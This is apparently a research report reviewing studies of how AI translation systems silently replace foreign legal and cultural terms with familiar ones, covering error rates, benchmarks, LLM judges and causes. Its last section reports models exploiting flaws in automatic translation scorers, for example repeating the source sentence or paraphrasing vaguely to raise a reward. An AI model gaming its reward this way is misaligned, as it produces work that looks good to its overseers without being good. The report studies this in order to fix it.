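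Their system uses GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model by now, in three roles. One copy translates, another marks errors from a list of 30 types, and a third revises. They tested it on 200 paragraphs of a single judgment from the Court of Final Appeal, using xCOMET, an automatic metric. The translating model scored 0.22 on its own and 0.84 when its prompt included five nearby paragraphs with their translations. Adding the error-marker and the reviser raised the score to 0.87, so most of the gain came from the translated paragraphs in the prompt. A score of 0.22 is oddly low for a model that translates fluently, so something other than terminology may have gone wrong in that first run. The metric also can't show whether a particular legal term was right.

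### What AI systems do with legal terms

The other evidence comes mostly from small studies of one language pair each. For a master's thesis at the University of Turku, *LLM-teknologiaa hyödyntävä kääntäminen*, Riihimäki (2026) had ChatGPT 5.2 and DeepL's Next-Gen model translate a press release of the EU Court of Justice from German into Finnish. The case was a copyright dispute over music sampling. Riihimäki divided the text into 40 segments and marked the errors under MQM, which assigns each error a type and a severity. A minor error counted as one point, a major error as five and a critical error as 25.

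| | ChatGPT 5.2 | DeepL Next-Gen |
|---|---|---|
| Minor errors | 96 | 85 |
| Major errors | 17 | 25 |
| Critical errors | 2 | 3 |
| Penalty points | 231 | 285 |
| Segments fit to publish unchanged | 5 of 40 | 3 of 40 |

DeepL translated "Bundesgerichtshof" into Finnish as "federal court" in one segment and "federal supreme court" in the next. Germany has several federal courts, so "federal court" is too vague. The Finnish for "federal supreme court" contains *korkein oikeus*, the name of Finland's Supreme Court, and Riihimäki objects that a different German court is the highest on constitutional questions. The word "federal" tells Finnish readers that the court is foreign, so this is not a silent error, but they could easily think that the press release is about two courts. The human translation kept "Bundesgerichtshof" and explained in brackets that it is Germany's highest federal court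 of general jurisdiction.

DeepL's mistranslation of *Rechtsstreit* is harder to spot than the errors in court names. The German word covers legal proceedings of any kind, and the press release uses it to explain how national courts refer questions to the EU Court. DeepL wrote *riita-asia*, which in Finnish law means only a civil case. A Finnish reader could conclude that criminal courts cannot refer questions to the EU Court. Because nothing in the Finnish text would suggest otherwise, this is a silent localisation error.

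Some errors that misstated the law were unrelated to localisation. German has a verb form for reporting someone else's claims, and the press release uses it for the musicians' allegation that a producer had copied their recording. Both systems presented the allegation as a finding by writing in Finnish that he had copied it.

Riihimäki both made the human translation and marked the errors, and acknowledges that this may have led to harsher marking of wordings that were merely different. The totals also include points for minor errors such as date formats, so they do not measure substitutions alone. The test dates from January 2026, and newer models may do better.

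In the Polish study, both AI systems produced an answer for all 17 mediation terms that Kizińska judged to have no exact Polish counterpart. The two human-built databases used for comparison together had entries for only five. When an entry is missing, the translator can see that the term needs thought. The AI systems gave no such warning, and DeepL's justice of the peace appeared with no more sign of doubt than its correct answers.

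Vinci had DeepL translate excerpts from three British criminal judgments into Romanian. (Vinci calls them Crown Court judgments, but all three come from the UK Supreme Court.) DeepL translated "magistrates' courts" as "tribunals of first instance" in one sentence and as *instanțele de magistratură*, which evokes the misleading *magistrat*, in the next. Vinci accepts the "tribunals" version as a sound paraphrase, but Romania has its own courts called *tribunale*, which rank above its lowest courts. "Crown Court" appeared in both English and Romanian, and DeepL explained none of these terms.

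Vinci also approves of *șerif* for the Scottish sheriff, arguing that Romanian has no equivalent. But a Scottish sheriff is a judge, and the passage is about bringing an accused person before one. Romanians who know the word from westerns will picture a police officer. Borrowing a foreign word is safe only if readers don't already know it with a different meaning.

Lawyers may be easier to mislead than lay readers because they know more about the term the system chose. Nazarov (2026), in *Rechtstranslatorische Verfahren der Künstlichen Intelligenz*, explores this in a case study of a French court ruling that several AI engines translated into German. Nazarov uses frame semantics, which treats a word as evoking a body of background knowledge, to analyse what each engine's choice of term would evoke for legal experts in the two systems. To take a made-up example, an engine might translate *tribunal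 judiciaire*, France's general court of first instance for civil cases, as "Landgericht". A German lay reader would learn that it was a court, but a German lawyer would also assume that the claim was above a certain value and that both sides had needed lawyers, which may be false in the French case.

The largest study found few errors of this kind. Singh, Boyshana and colleagues (2026), in *Towards English–Mizo Legal Machine Translation*, collected 13,168 sentence pairs from Indian judgments and their translations into Mizo, a language of north-east India with about 830,000 speakers. The professional translators kept "court" in English every time and "magistrate" almost every time, but "accused" only 8.5% of the time and "conviction" 5%. Singh and colleagues think translators keep the English word where another could leave doubt about which institution or law the judge meant. Marks puts "Landgericht"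 in brackets for much the same reason.

Singh and colleagues then further trained NLLB-200, an NMT system from Meta, on 11,522 of the pairs. In 230 test segments chosen for their legal terms, its choice matched the translator's in 150. In 50 segments the system copied an English term, such as "evidence", where the translator had used a Mizo word, and in 19 it used a Mizo word where the translator had kept the English term. In five segments it used a Mizo word that changed the legal meaning, such as *pawikhawihtu*, "troublemaker", for "accused".

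Most readers of Mizo would recognise the 50 copied words as English. They would have no such clue that "troublemaker" is wrong, and the word presumes a person's guilt before the court has decided it. Five cases in 230 is a low rate, but it may not hold for other languages. The judgments came from courts with jurisdiction over Mizoram, and Mizo has no legal vocabulary from a rival system, so the model had no local institution to substitute. A model translating a German judgment into Finnish or Polish has a full set of Finnish or Polish institutions it could substitute.

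### When a functional equivalent misstates the law

A functional equivalent is acceptable if readers who apply their own system's rules to it still reach the right conclusion for their purpose. DeepL's Romanian version translates "solicitor" as *avocat*, a general word for a lawyer, and Vinci approves because Romania does not divide the profession into solicitors and barristers. The translation works in this passage, which is about letters from solicitors to prosecutors, because it matters only that lawyers wrote them. *Avocat* would misstate the law in a passage about who may argue a case in the higher courts, because traditionally barristers had that right and solicitors did not.

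In the same passage, DeepL invented a Romanian term for Northern Ireland's Public Prosecution Service. Vinci would use *Ministerul Public*, the name of Romania's prosecution service. With "of Northern Ireland" after it, this is a fair equivalent in a sentence about who received a letter, but it would be wrong in a sentence about who led the investigation, because prosecutors direct criminal investigations in Romania and the police do so in Northern Ireland.

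Kizińska suggests a functional equivalent that is harder to defend. Kizińska thinks the most accurate Polish term for the German *zertifizierter Mediator*, who must complete at least 120 hours of training, is *stały mediator*, a mediator on a regional court's register. Polish law recommends training for mediators but does not require it, and no Polish court has approved the German mediator, so a client would not find the name on the register. "Certified mediator", the literal version that both AI systems gave, is not a Polish legal title and does not imply registration.

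Small differences between terms can also cost people money. Spanish insurance policies often cover *robo* and exclude *hurto*. If a Spanish tourist in the United States loses a laptop through a smashed car window, the police may well record the theft as "larceny", and translating that as *hurto* could be enough for the insurer to refuse the claim.

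## Where models substitute familiar terms, and how often

Substituted terms outside the law seldom have consequences as serious as a lost insurance claim, but errors are harder to identify because no statute defines proverbs, sauces or polite forms of address for relatives. Researchers mostly score these translations for quality or sort them by strategy. None of the studies below counts silent localisation errors specifically, so their figures show where models go wrong and the direction of their bias, but only roughly how often they substitute a familiar term.

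The two most detailed studies, both from 2026, appear to contradict each other. One found that models with no special instructions stay fairly close to the source, while the other found that they clearly tend to adapt it to the reader.

### Two tests built from novels

The CanMT benchmark in *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* contains 1,470 sentences from classic novels, each with a published human translation. The novels include *Don Quixote*, *Anna Karenina*, *The Great Gatsby* and Yu Hua's *To Live*, and the sentences cover 12 translation directions among English, Spanish, Russian, Japanese and Chinese. To find test sentences, the researchers had two LLMs mark culture-specific items and a third filter the list. They then picked a varied sample, and human annotators removed or repaired mismatched pairs.

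They ran 22 systems on these sentences, from general LLMs to Google Translate. An LLM judge, OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, compared each output with the human translation and scored it from 1 to 7 on five dimensions:

- contextual accuracy, meaning whether the item keeps the sense the author intended;
- cultural adaptation, meaning whether the new readers will understand the item without a cultural clash or the loss of its core;
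- functional equivalence, meaning whether the sentence still does its job, such as criticising or persuading;
- fidelity, meaning whether the literal content survives;
- naturalness.

The overall score is the plain average of the five dimensions. One of the examples illustrating them is a clear case of substitution. In the Chinese sentence a woman is playing the *pipa*, a kind of lute, but in the bad translation she is picking at a banjo.

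Grok 4.1 scored highest at 5.18, just ahead of GPT-4 at 5.14. Google Translate scored 4.50, and NLLB-200, the NMT system that the Mizo legal study built on, scored lowest at 3.10. Within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the score rose with model size, from 4.10 for the smallest model to 4.91 for the largest.

Wang and Di tested only Chinese into Japanese, but in much greater depth. They had eight LLMs translate 500 short segments from *Dream of the Red Chamber*, 100 in each of five cultural categories. Eight native speakers of Chinese and eight of Japanese scored the results on a five-point scale. Half of each group were graduate students and half were professors, and all specialised in the other country's language or culture. Each rater read 125 segments, with nine unlabelled translations of each in shuffled order. Eight were by the LLMs and one was by Ito Sohei, whose Japanese version of the novel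 went through four revisions over nearly fifty years.

Ito averaged 4.27 and the models 3.64. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest among the models, at 3.89, and also led on accuracy and fluency, but it came only third on conveying cultural meaning and on readability as judged by native speakers. A model's general translation quality is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a custom or a proverb.

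### Which items cause trouble

Both studies report scores by type of item. Their categories don't match exactly and their scales differ, so only the order within each column is meaningful.

| Type of item | Twelve-direction benchmark, contextual accuracy (out of 7) | Chinese–Japanese study, overall quality (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Places, plants, weather | 5.03 | 3.82 |
| Organisations and institutions | 4.88 | part of "society" |
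| Objects, food, clothing | 4.64 | 3.87 |
| Religion | part of "customs" | 3.64 |
| Customs and social life | 4.58 | 3.40 |
| Idioms, proverbs and other language play | 4.39 | 3.47 |

Place names are easy to translate because most have a settled equivalent in the other language. Any model trained on English text about China can translate 长江 as "Yangtze River". Idioms are hard to translate because their words are a poor guide to their meaning. In one sentence from *To Live*, the narrator's father calls him a hopeless case, with an idiom that literally means beyond the help of medicine. A model translated the sentence as "I was raised without medicine, my mother said."

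The good score for institutions is thin evidence that models can translate a title such as Landrat. The examples that define the category are NASA and Harvard University, which don't need translating. CanMT lists 360 items of this type, but 196 of them are Russian, a language the benchmark translates only into Chinese. Wang and Di place institutions under "society", their lowest-scoring category, but they attribute that score to etiquette and honorifics, not offices. Neither study provides much evidence of how models handle a foreign official's title.

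Units of measurement are a better example of an error that goes unnoticed. One Chinese sentence gives a distance in *li*, a unit of about half a kilometre, and the English translation gives the same number in miles. The distance is now more than three times the original, but it looks ordinary, so an English reader has no reason to doubt it. This meets every condition for a silent localisation error. Converting the number as well as the unit would have been a good adaptation.

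Running the model again does not reliably fix these errors. The CanMT researchers took the worst-scoring sentences from five strong models and had each model translate them twice more. On contextual accuracy, 42% to 51% of the low scores stayed at 3 or below in all three versions. The researchers read a sample of these failures and found that the recurring causes included mishandled units, mistranslated cultural items, hallucinations, words with several meanings and stilted phrasing.

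Most errors in the Chinese–Japanese study were also mistranslations, which tend to leave no visible sign in the output. Wang and Di found no obvious error in 55% to 58% of the segments from the three best models, and a mistranslation in 25% to 36%. DeepSeek-R1 was the weakest, with no obvious error in 33.8% of segments and a mistranslation in 52.7%. Models left Chinese text untranslated in under 7% of segments and dropped content in at most about 5%.

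A character in the novel says that she has a flower grave in a far corner of the garden, where she buries fallen petals. The non-reasoning version of Qwen3 translated this into Japanese as "I am visiting a grave in that strange corner", using *ohakamairi*, the everyday word for paying one's respects at a family grave. Wang and Di discuss only the "strange corner", a misreading of the Chinese for an out-of-the-way one. The grave is the worse mistake, because it turns a private and rather eccentric ritual, one of the most famous in Chinese fiction, into a custom familiar to Japanese readers. The model may only have missed the word for "flower", but the reader gets the same false picture.

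### Staying close to the source or adapting it

CanMT used three prompts to find out how models translate by default. The default prompt asked only for a translation. Another imposed Newmark's communicative translation, telling the model to "adapt phrasing, idioms, and culturally specific items to ensure fluency". The third imposed semantic translation, telling it to "stay close to the source wording and avoid unnecessary adaptation". The study then measured which of the two constrained versions the default output resembled more.

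The measure was cosine similarity. A program turns each translation into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, and treats the list as an arrow in space. For two translations with arrows $a$ and $b$, the similarity is

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

which is 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls as they diverge. For most models the default translation was closer to the semantic version, and this held when the researchers varied how much randomness they allowed in the output.

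The quality scores fit this result. Across twelve model set-ups, the communicative prompt raised naturalness in eleven and lowered fidelity in ten. GPT-4o gained 0.33 points for naturalness and lost 0.16 for fidelity, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 0.35 for fidelity without gaining in naturalness. The semantic prompt lowered naturalness in eleven set-ups with almost no benefit to fidelity, which rose in five and fell in seven. If the default is already close to the semantic end, the semantic prompt can't move it much further.

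Wang and Di instead sorted each translation into one of four classes: domestication, foreignisation, a hybrid, or other. They found a clear preference for domestication in all eight models, and a stronger one in the models that reason at length before answering. They also report that models used a single strategy in over 80% of cases, but that figure combines domestication and foreignisation, so it is not the rate of domestication alone.

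In one of their examples, a Chinese expression calls a person much in demand a "fragrant bun". Ito kept the bun and explained it in brackets. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used a Japanese idiom for being in demand that mentions an octopus, and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote "popular person". A proverb in the novel says that even a clever wife can't make porridge without rice. DeepSeek-R1 replaced it with a Japanese proverb about not being able to wave sleeves one doesn't have, and Gemini replaced it with a remark that there is no business without capital.

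These results are compatible because the two measures capture different things. Cosine similarity compares whole translations, so a single replaced noun barely changes it. The mayor sentence and its faithful version would probably score as very similar. The comparison is also relative, showing that default output is less adapted than what the same model writes when told to adapt. A model could put a banjo in all three versions without affecting the result.

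Wang and Di's labels do respond to a single item, but their domestication class is broad. It includes localisation, cultural substitution, functional equivalents and generalisation, so "popular person" counts as domesticated even though it adds nothing Japanese. This report classes that as neutralisation, not substitution. The paper does not report who assigned the labels or how well the labellers agreed, which matters because the judgement is so loose.

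The two studies also used different texts. Wang and Di's segments are short, come from an eighteenth-century novel, and were chosen because they are dense with cultural references. A fifth of them are idioms and set phrases, which often become nonsense when a model translates them word for word. Most of CanMT's sentences come from plainer prose, where one cultural item may appear among twenty ordinary words. Japanese proverbs also overlap with Chinese ones, so a Japanese equivalent is often available. Differences between the models are a less likely explanation, because both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, other DeepSeek and Qwen3 models, and closely related models from OpenAI and Google.

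The best interpretation of the two studies together is that models mostly follow the source sentence and adapt it at particular points, especially where a literal translation would sound odd, though neither study measured this directly.

They also disagree about which kind of translation is better. CanMT illustrates cultural adaptation with the Chinese saying "speak of Cao Cao and Cao Cao arrives" (Cao Cao was a warlord), and prefers "speak of the devil" to a literal translation. Wang and Di would call that domestication and regret the loss of the warlord. Either choice is defensible for most novels, because a proverb usually doesn't refer to anything specific that a translation could get wrong, and few readers will be misled about anything important. However, someone reading the Japanese translation would reasonably assume that the character in the Chinese original had mentioned sleeves.

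Models also make the opposite mistake. Another phrase in the novel means roughly "praising this and commending that", and it contains the numbers three and four purely for rhythm. DeepSeek-V3 translated it as praise for three people and commendation for four.

### When the human translator substitutes more

For translation from Bulgarian into English, however, the comparison gives a different result. Nedelcheva (2025), in *Naming Culture Specifics*, compared ChatGPT-5 with the translator Angela Rodel on 178 excerpts from Georgi Gospodinov's novel *Time Shelter*. Rodel tended to domesticate, while ChatGPT-5 mostly kept the foreign item.

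ChatGPT-5 and Rodel differed in how they translated the items on a plate of socialist-era food. The Bulgarian text lists a *kebapche*, a grilled roll of minced meat, and *lyutenitsa*, a relish. ChatGPT-5 kept both words. Rodel wrote "sausages" and "ajvar", a related relish that English readers are more likely to have seen in a shop. This is not localisation in the strict sense, because ajvar does not belong to the reader's own culture, and the bracketing condition hardly matters to a diner. The substitution is still silent, though, and Nedelcheva points out that it removes a specifically Bulgarian reference.

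The human translation gave the reader more information about other items. The novel quotes a line of a song that Bulgarians of a certain age will know from school. Rodel added that it was "a socialist children's song", while ChatGPT-5 translated the line without explaining it. ChatGPT-5 also kept the newspaper title *Rabotnichesko Delo* without saying it was the Communist Party's paper, although the surrounding sentence about party congresses gives a fair hint.

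The Bulgarian text mentions the "flying" cavalry, as a unit of about 200 rebels was called in the uprising of April 1876. Rodel and ChatGPT-5 both dropped "flying" from their translations, so English readers cannot know that the author meant a particular unit.

The study is a close reading of selected examples and gives no counts, so "mostly" is Nedelcheva's impression. It covers one model, one novel and one translation direction. Still, its finding contrasts with the Red Chamber result, where the human kept the image and the models replaced it. The type of item explains part of the difference, since a model can write the name of a relish or a newspaper in English letters. It doesn't explain all of it, because ChatGPT-5 also translated figures of speech literally. Where Gospodinov writes that the past grows like burdock, ChatGPT-5 kept the burdock and Rodel chose "weed".

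Differences between the human translators probably matter as much. Ito is known for annotation, and Rodel was writing for the English-language trade market, where publishers like translations to read smoothly, as Venuti complained. Newer models may also be more literal than older ones, or translation into English may differ from translation into Japanese. Three studies are too few to separate these explanations.

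### Recognising the right term without using it

A model might substitute a familiar word because it has never learnt the right one, or because it fails to use the right one even though it has learnt it. The CanMT paper tried to tell these causes apart. GPT-4o wrote a multiple-choice question for each culture-specific item, with four possible translations, one of them correct, and seven models answered the questions. The paper then compared the models' translations of sentences for which they had answered every question correctly with their translations of the other sentences.

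Translations were better on average when the model had chosen the correct answers. The largest Qwen2.5 model averaged 5.11 for contextual accuracy on sentences where all its answers were correct and 4.52 on the others, while Llama-3-8B averaged 4.01 and 3.23. But many translations were poor even when the model had chosen the right answer, which the researchers call the knowledge-application gap. One model correctly chose "stubbornness" for a Chinese word that literally combines "heart" and "eye", but its translation of the same sentence began "Women are all heart-eyed".

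The gap in that example is real, but the test probably overstates it, because choosing the right wording from a list is much easier than producing it unprompted. A model that could eliminate three bad options would not necessarily have come up with "stubbornness" itself. The wrong options also had to be seriously misleading, which makes them easier to rule out. A person who can pick out "district administrator" beside three absurd alternatives might still write "mayor" when working quickly.

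If a model already has the cultural knowledge, asking for it before translation should help. The researchers tested this on four models with a two-stage method. The model first lists the culture-specific items in the sentence, explains each one and recommends a translation, then translates the sentence using those notes. They report a consistent improvement, which holds for the two larger models. On sentences whose questions it had answered correctly, Qwen2.5-32B rose from 4.89 to 5.21 for contextual accuracy and from 5.17 to 5.37 for cultural adaptation. On the remaining sentences it gained about half as much.

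The smaller models did not benefit reliably. Llama-3-8B's contextual accuracy did not change, and its cultural adaptation fell from 4.44 to 4.30 on the sentences it should have handled best. Qwen2.5-7B improved on three of the four measures and got worse on the other. This is probably because a weak model's notes contain mistakes, which the second stage carries into the translation. For example, if a model's first-stage notes describe a Landrat as a mayor, its translation will repeat the error.

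### Whether the scores would register a substitution

All the CanMT figures depend on an LLM judge, and its instructions give some reason to doubt that it would mark down "the mayor" as a translation of "Landrat". A translation that leaves the cultural item untranslated can score at most 2 out of 7 for contextual accuracy and for cultural adaptation. One that mixes in foreign words should score 1 or 2 for fidelity, functional equivalence and naturalness. Applied strictly, these rules would give low scores to "the Landrat" and even "district administrator (Landrat)", while "the mayor" breaks none of them. The rules are sensible for catching models that lapse into the wrong language, but they make the benchmark poorly suited to measuring the benefits of keeping an original term.

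Three cases that the researchers picked out show how the judge behaved with and without a human translation to compare against.

| Translation | Score without a reference | Score with one | What the reference revealed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept the Chinese weight *jin* | 2 | 6 | The human translator had kept it too |
| Used "the early bird" for a Chinese saying about a slow bird | 7 | 4 | The saying is about humility |
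| Gave a distance in *li* as miles | 6 | 3 | The unit was wrong |

Without a reference translation, the judge penalised the foreign word and rewarded both substitutions. These are hand-picked cases, and on average the reference made less difference. The researchers measured agreement between the judge and human scorers with Kendall's $\tau$, which looks at every pair of translations and asks whether two scorers put them in the same order:

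$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Here $C$ is the number of pairs on which the scorers agree and $D$ the number on which they disagree, ignoring ties. Complete agreement gives 1 and no relation gives 0. The judge's $\tau$ against human scores ranged from 0.39 to 0.47 across the five dimensions with references, and from 0.36 to 0.45 without them.

A $\tau$ of 0.45 means that two scorers order roughly 72 pairs in 100 the same way. The two professional annotators who scored each direction agreed with each other about as closely, at 0.42 to 0.49, so the judge appears to be about as good as a second human. The comparison slightly favours the judge because, before testing it, the researchers removed translations on which the two annotators differed by more than two points. When the judge rescored about 1,400 translations, its new scores agreed with its old ones at 0.56 to 0.64. These levels of agreement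 are high enough for comparing systems over hundreds of sentences but too low for deciding whether a particular sentence contains an error.

A reference translation also reflects its translator's habits. If Rodel's version of *Time Shelter* were the reference, a judge might well mark ChatGPT-5 down for writing "lyutenitsa" where Rodel wrote "ajvar".

Wang and Di's results are less favourable to automatic scoring. They compared their human scores with the automatic metrics BLEU and xCOMET, and with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro as LLM judges. In ranking the eight models, xCOMET and the two judges reached a $\tau$ of between 0.21 and 0.36, which means they ordered 17 to 19 of the 28 pairs of models as the human evaluators did. Random ordering would match 14 on average, and with so few models the difference could be due to chance. BLEU's $\tau$ was below 0.1. On individual translations, all four methods'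 scores were at most very weakly related to the human scores.

Their judges saw only the Chinese text and the output, not Ito's translation, which may explain part of the contrast with CanMT. The human scores the judges were trying to match also depended on who gave them. Students scored consistently higher than professors, and the groups' readability scores differed by almost a whole point for some of the weaker models. But students gave Ito 3.70 for readability, lower than some of the models, while professors gave him 4.52. Interviews afterwards showed that students had valued easy reading, while professors wanted a register that suited an old and formal book even if it slowed the reader down.

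The evaluators' nationality mattered especially for cultural items. Chinese evaluators paid more attention to faithfulness to the source culture, and Japanese evaluators to whether the wording was appropriate in Japanese. Neither group scored consistently higher, but a translation that favoured one of these concerns risked a lower mark from the evaluators who cared more about the other. If only target-language readers judge an AI translation, they are likely to be lenient about substitutions, even if they can read the original, as these evaluators could.

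### What the numbers allow

These studies don't show how often models substitute familiar terms in everyday use. Wang and Di's mistranslation figures of 25% to 53% come from passages that graduate students selected for their cultural difficulty, and they include errors with no cultural element. The substitution rate in those passages could still be higher than these figures, because a fluent local proverb may well have been rated "no obvious error". A typical business email or news story has far fewer culture-specific items per page, so it should have fewer errors per page too.

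Testing on famous novels may also overstate how well the models translate. Published translations and extensive commentary on *Don Quixote* and *Dream of the Red Chamber* are probably in the training data, while nothing comparable exists for a notice from a rural district office. However, both benchmarks used isolated passages, and a model given the whole chapter might correctly interpret a flower grave as a grave for flowers.

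OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o4-mini and the GPT-5 that Nedelcheva used, and Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba have replaced the versions tested in the two benchmarks. Larger models did better in CanMT, so the newer models probably make fewer outright mistakes, but it is less clear that they substitute familiar terms less often. In CanMT, letting a model reason before it answered raised the average score by 0.09 to 0.18 points, with the biggest gain in fidelity. In the Red Chamber study, reasoning raised Qwen3's score from 3.30 to 3.65, but DeepSeek's reasoning model scored well below its ordinary one, and the reasoning models as a group domesticated more.

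## Why a model chooses the familiar term

A common English phrase can beat a more exact one simply because it is common. Bayes' rule, a basic result in probability, shows how. For a source text $x$ and a candidate translation $y$,

$$P(y \mid x) \propto P(x \mid y)\,P(y)$$

where $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The last factor, the prior, is how probable the English is before anyone looks at the German. The other factor, the fit, is how probable the German would be if the English were what its author meant. Here is the rule applied to "Landrat", with invented figures:

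| Candidate | Fit | Prior | Fit × prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| district administrator | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 |
| mayor | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

The exact title fits three times as well as "mayor" but is ten times as rare, so "mayor" is more probable. If these were the only two candidates, "mayor" would have a probability of 77%, and a system that always outputs the most probable translation would write it every time.

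The example depends heavily on the fit of 0.3 assigned to "mayor". "Mayor" wins only if its fit is above 0.09, and a good estimate would probably be lower than that, because German texts about mayors normally use *Bürgermeister*. A strong prior therefore can't be the whole explanation. Either the system has a poor estimate of what "Landrat" means, or its training has made "mayor" look like a normal translation or given fluent English extra weight.

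Bayes' rule is only a way of analysing the outcome, because today's systems don't compute the prior and the fit separately. As *New Confidence Measures for Statistical Machine Translation* (2009) explains, older systems took the prior from a model of the target language and the fit from a model of paired texts, then searched for the translation that best combined the two.

*Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation* (Lim, Vylomova and colleagues, 2024) estimates both the fit and the prior for a modern system, NLLB-200. It estimates the fit by running the model backwards, from translation to source, and the prior by having the model score the translation without the source. One example is "I issued you a refund of the book". A German translation with *gab* ("gave") fits the English less well than one with *ausgestellt* ("issued"), but it is more ordinary German, and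 the model made it about six times as probable. Human annotators rated the *gab* version the least accurate and the most fluent of three translations.

For most of the sentences examined, in both human and machine translations, versions that fit better tended to have a lower prior. Across a whole collection of sentences, however, fit and prior rose together, so a benchmark average can hide this trade-off. The model's estimates are a rough guide, since they showed a strong trade-off on different sentences than human ratings did.

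*You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that, near the limit of what any system could achieve, making translations more natural makes them less accurate in virtually every practical case. The paper's example is *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" loses the fact that the teacher is a woman, while "My female teacher is nice" keeps it but sounds odd. The paper calls a system perfectly natural if nobody could tell its output as a whole from text originally written in the target language. Such a system would hardly ever write "district administrator (Landrat)", because people writing in English hardly ever do.

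The proof is less informative about systems well short of that limit. In human ratings from a 2024 translation competition, accuracy and fluency rose together among the weaker systems and diverged only among the strongest.

### Rare terms and missing knowledge

If models substitute because they have never learnt the foreign item, errors should cluster on obscure items. Lee, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2*, tested this by having 13 models translate 5,082 English questions into Korean. The questions contained names of things such as films, books and dishes. The researchers couldn't see the training data, so they used each item's Wikipedia page views in 2024 as a proxy for how often it appeared there, and sorted the items into five bands. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure only how well the models translated the names.

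| System | Fewest views | Low-mid | Mid | Mid-high | Most views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.44 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| o1 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4o | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| NLLB-200 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| Average of all 13 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.36 |

Popularity raises the score, but nearly all the gain comes in the top band, which starts at about 157,000 views a year. Below that, the score hardly depends on whether an item is obscure or fairly well known, and NLLB-200 doesn't improve with popularity at all. This is discouraging for translators of official documents, because most titles of local officials and names of lower courts are probably far below the top band. BLEU and COMET, which score whole sentences, barely changed from band to band.

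The study is less helpful on what models write when they get a name wrong. Two bilingual annotators checked 50 translations from each model and found errors in 459 of the 650, including 266 wrong names. The main causes were literal, phonetic and word-for-word translation. The film-review site Rotten Tomatoes, for instance, can be translated as the Korean for spoiled tomatoes. A localisation error would have replaced it with a Korean review site, which isn't the typical failure Lee and colleagues describe.

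So ignorance can explain why a model gets a term wrong, but not why it picks a familiar one. Its choice of substitute probably depends on which words the target language has. English has "mayor", which is close to "Landrat", but Korean has no everyday word that nearly means Rotten Tomatoes, and Mizo had no competing legal vocabulary for the Indian judgments.

Wrong answers also make models seem to know less than they do. *The Masked Advantage* (2026) compared about 80 models on questions about 13 places, asked in English and in the local language. It included questions with no cultural content to separate weak command of a language from missing knowledge. After adjustment for language skill, models accessed local knowledge better in the local language in nearly all settings. A model may therefore be able to draw on more accurate knowledge of the Landrat in German than in the English it is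 writing.

### What translators left in the training data

Models learn partly from human translations, and human translators also replace foreign terms with familiar ones. If many of them translated "Landrat" as "mayor", a model would rate "mayor" as a better fit. This explanation is plausible, but none of these researchers traced a particular substitution back to the training texts.

Models tend to translate more literally than humans do, which suggests that they don't simply copy translators' habits. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) measured how literal translations from English were in 54 target languages and locales. Its index runs from 0 (free) to 1 (literal) and combines measures such as how closely the words and grammar of the source and the translation line up. Human translators scored 0.582. NLLB-200 and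 the Qwen3 models scored between 0.61 and 0.62, and the larger Gemma 4 model came closest to the humans at 0.594.

The likely reason is how a system picks its output. When NLLB-200 drew words at random according to their probabilities, instead of searching for the most probable sentence, its score fell to between 0.58 and 0.59, about the human level, but its translations became much worse. The network seems to have learnt the variation among translators, which the search for a single best answer then removes.

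The same mechanism could produce "mayor" even if most translators avoided it. Out of 100 translators, 20 might write "mayor", while 15 each write "district administrator", "county commissioner", "head of the district authority" and plain "Landrat", and the rest give scattered answers. "Mayor" would then be the most common single answer, even though 60 translators chose one of the four reasonable versions. The risk should be highest for offices with no settled English title, such as "Landrat". Nobody has tested this, but it would be easy to do with a list of such offices and a collection of published translations.

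### What tuning rewards

After basic training, many developers use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model towards outputs that earn a high score, or preference tuning, which adjusts it towards the better of two answers. If the scorer can't detect a substitution, tuning does nothing to remove it. People who judge only the translation can't detect one, because "mayor" looks fine to them.

*Mending the Holes* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) shows that MetricX, an automatic scorer, can give high scores to bad translations. MetricX predicts translation quality from the source and the translation, on a scale from −25 to 0, with 0 being the best. In one example, the task was to translate an English sentence about gymnastics into Chinese. A translation into Korean scored −2.36, and a lightly reworded copy of the English scored −3.08. A Chinese version with an invented clause about athletes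 not having to worry about safety scored highest of the three, at −2.05. Models trained on such scores learnt to exploit these errors, and in some languages they even repeated the source sentence.

Liu and colleagues closed the gaps by also checking the output's language and whether each source word has a counterpart in the translation. Neither check would obviously catch "mayor" as a translation of "Landrat", since it is English and a plausible counterpart. Their fix may even discourage the better rendering, because it hides passages that seem to be in the wrong language before counting counterparts. A translation that kept "Landrat" alone could therefore lose credit for the word.

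In *Translation with Thought*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that when they rewarded a model only for a high score on COMET or a related metric, that score rose while BLEU, which counts words shared with a human translation, fell rapidly. The model had begun to paraphrase vaguely, a form of neutralisation, or to copy words from the source. Rewarding BLEU and COMET together solved the problem, though BLEU will also reward a substitution if the human translator made the same one.

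Other results go against the idea that tuning favours fluency over accuracy. In the 2024 competition, the translation company Unbabel entered a system clearly optimised for COMET. It led on the automatic scores, but human raters preferred other systems. According to Flamich and colleagues, it was strong on accuracy but weak on fluency. Tuning can also aim at accuracy directly. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) reports that preference tuning against detached output cut a model's hallucination rate by 96%, from an initial 0.127%. Hallucinations are easier to find automatically than substitutions, so the method may not carry over to substitutions.

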